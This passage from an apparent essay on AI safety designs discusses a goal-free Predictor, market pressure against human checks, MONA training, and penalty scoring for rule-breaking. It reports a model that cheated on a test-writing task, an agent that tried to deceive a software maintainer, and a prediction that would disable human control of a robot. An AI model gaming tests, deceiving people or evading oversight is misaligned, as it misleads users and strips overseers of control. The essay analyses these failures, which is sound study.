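I find the defender's reply convincing about the Predictor alone, but much less convincing about what people will build with it. The defender also conceded that connecting such a system to the world in a feedback loop could easily produce dangerous agency. Honesty still helps in that case, because a Predictor that recommends switching off the receiver would also predict, if asked, that this stops people from controlling the robot. This helps only if someone asks and then acts on the answer.

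Competition makes that harder. If an agent takes 200 steps and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checks add 100 minutes to the job. A rival that skips them will be faster and cheaper, and AISafety.info expects people to stop taking part once their help only slows the system down. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe pressure from profit and national security to build more autonomous systems. In 2026, the leading companies train their models on whole tasks and sell them as agents, which fits that account.

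Shah replies that a system with a real chance of causing a catastrophe is not efficient, so safer designs can compete with it more easily than it seems. This argument holds only if companies recognise the danger and would suffer the harm themselves. Shah admits that they may underestimate the danger or feel forced to race. Much of the harm may also fall on outsiders, like the software maintainer whom an agent tried to deceive in July. Bengio and colleagues hope that a safer way to get most of the benefits would make it easier for governments to agree on limits, which is plausible but requires the safer systems to exist first.

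Safer training can also be the better commercial choice. In the test-writing task, the MONA model scored lower than the model that cheated, but it wrote better programs. A customer who could tell good programs from bad would have preferred it, though one who relied on the score would have chosen the other model.

A more modest approach is to keep agents but change what they do when they get stuck. For instance, a developer could require a model to fail a task rather than work around its rules.

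Such a rule leaves the goal in place and adds a limit that takes priority over it. To have much effect, the rule would have to change the scores in training. If a pass earns 1 point and a failure 0, a model that can pass only by breaking a rule scores higher by breaking it. If each detected breach lost 2 points, honest failure would score higher on average, but only if the checker detected more than half of the breaches. MONA does not depend on detecting the cheating, though it needs an overseer who can judge each step.

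### Harms that need no goal

Even if all these designs worked, some harms would remain. The trading router that lost $460 million and the programs that priced a book at $23 million had no goals, so removing goals would not have prevented those failures. People could also misuse a perfectly honest predictor, for instance by asking it how to build a weapon. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor.

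A prediction can be accurate and still do harm when people act on it. Krueger and colleagues describe a medical case in which a system predicted that patients with asthma had a lower risk from pneumonia than other patients. The prediction matched the records because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed less care would have withdrawn the treatment that was keeping patients with asthma safe.
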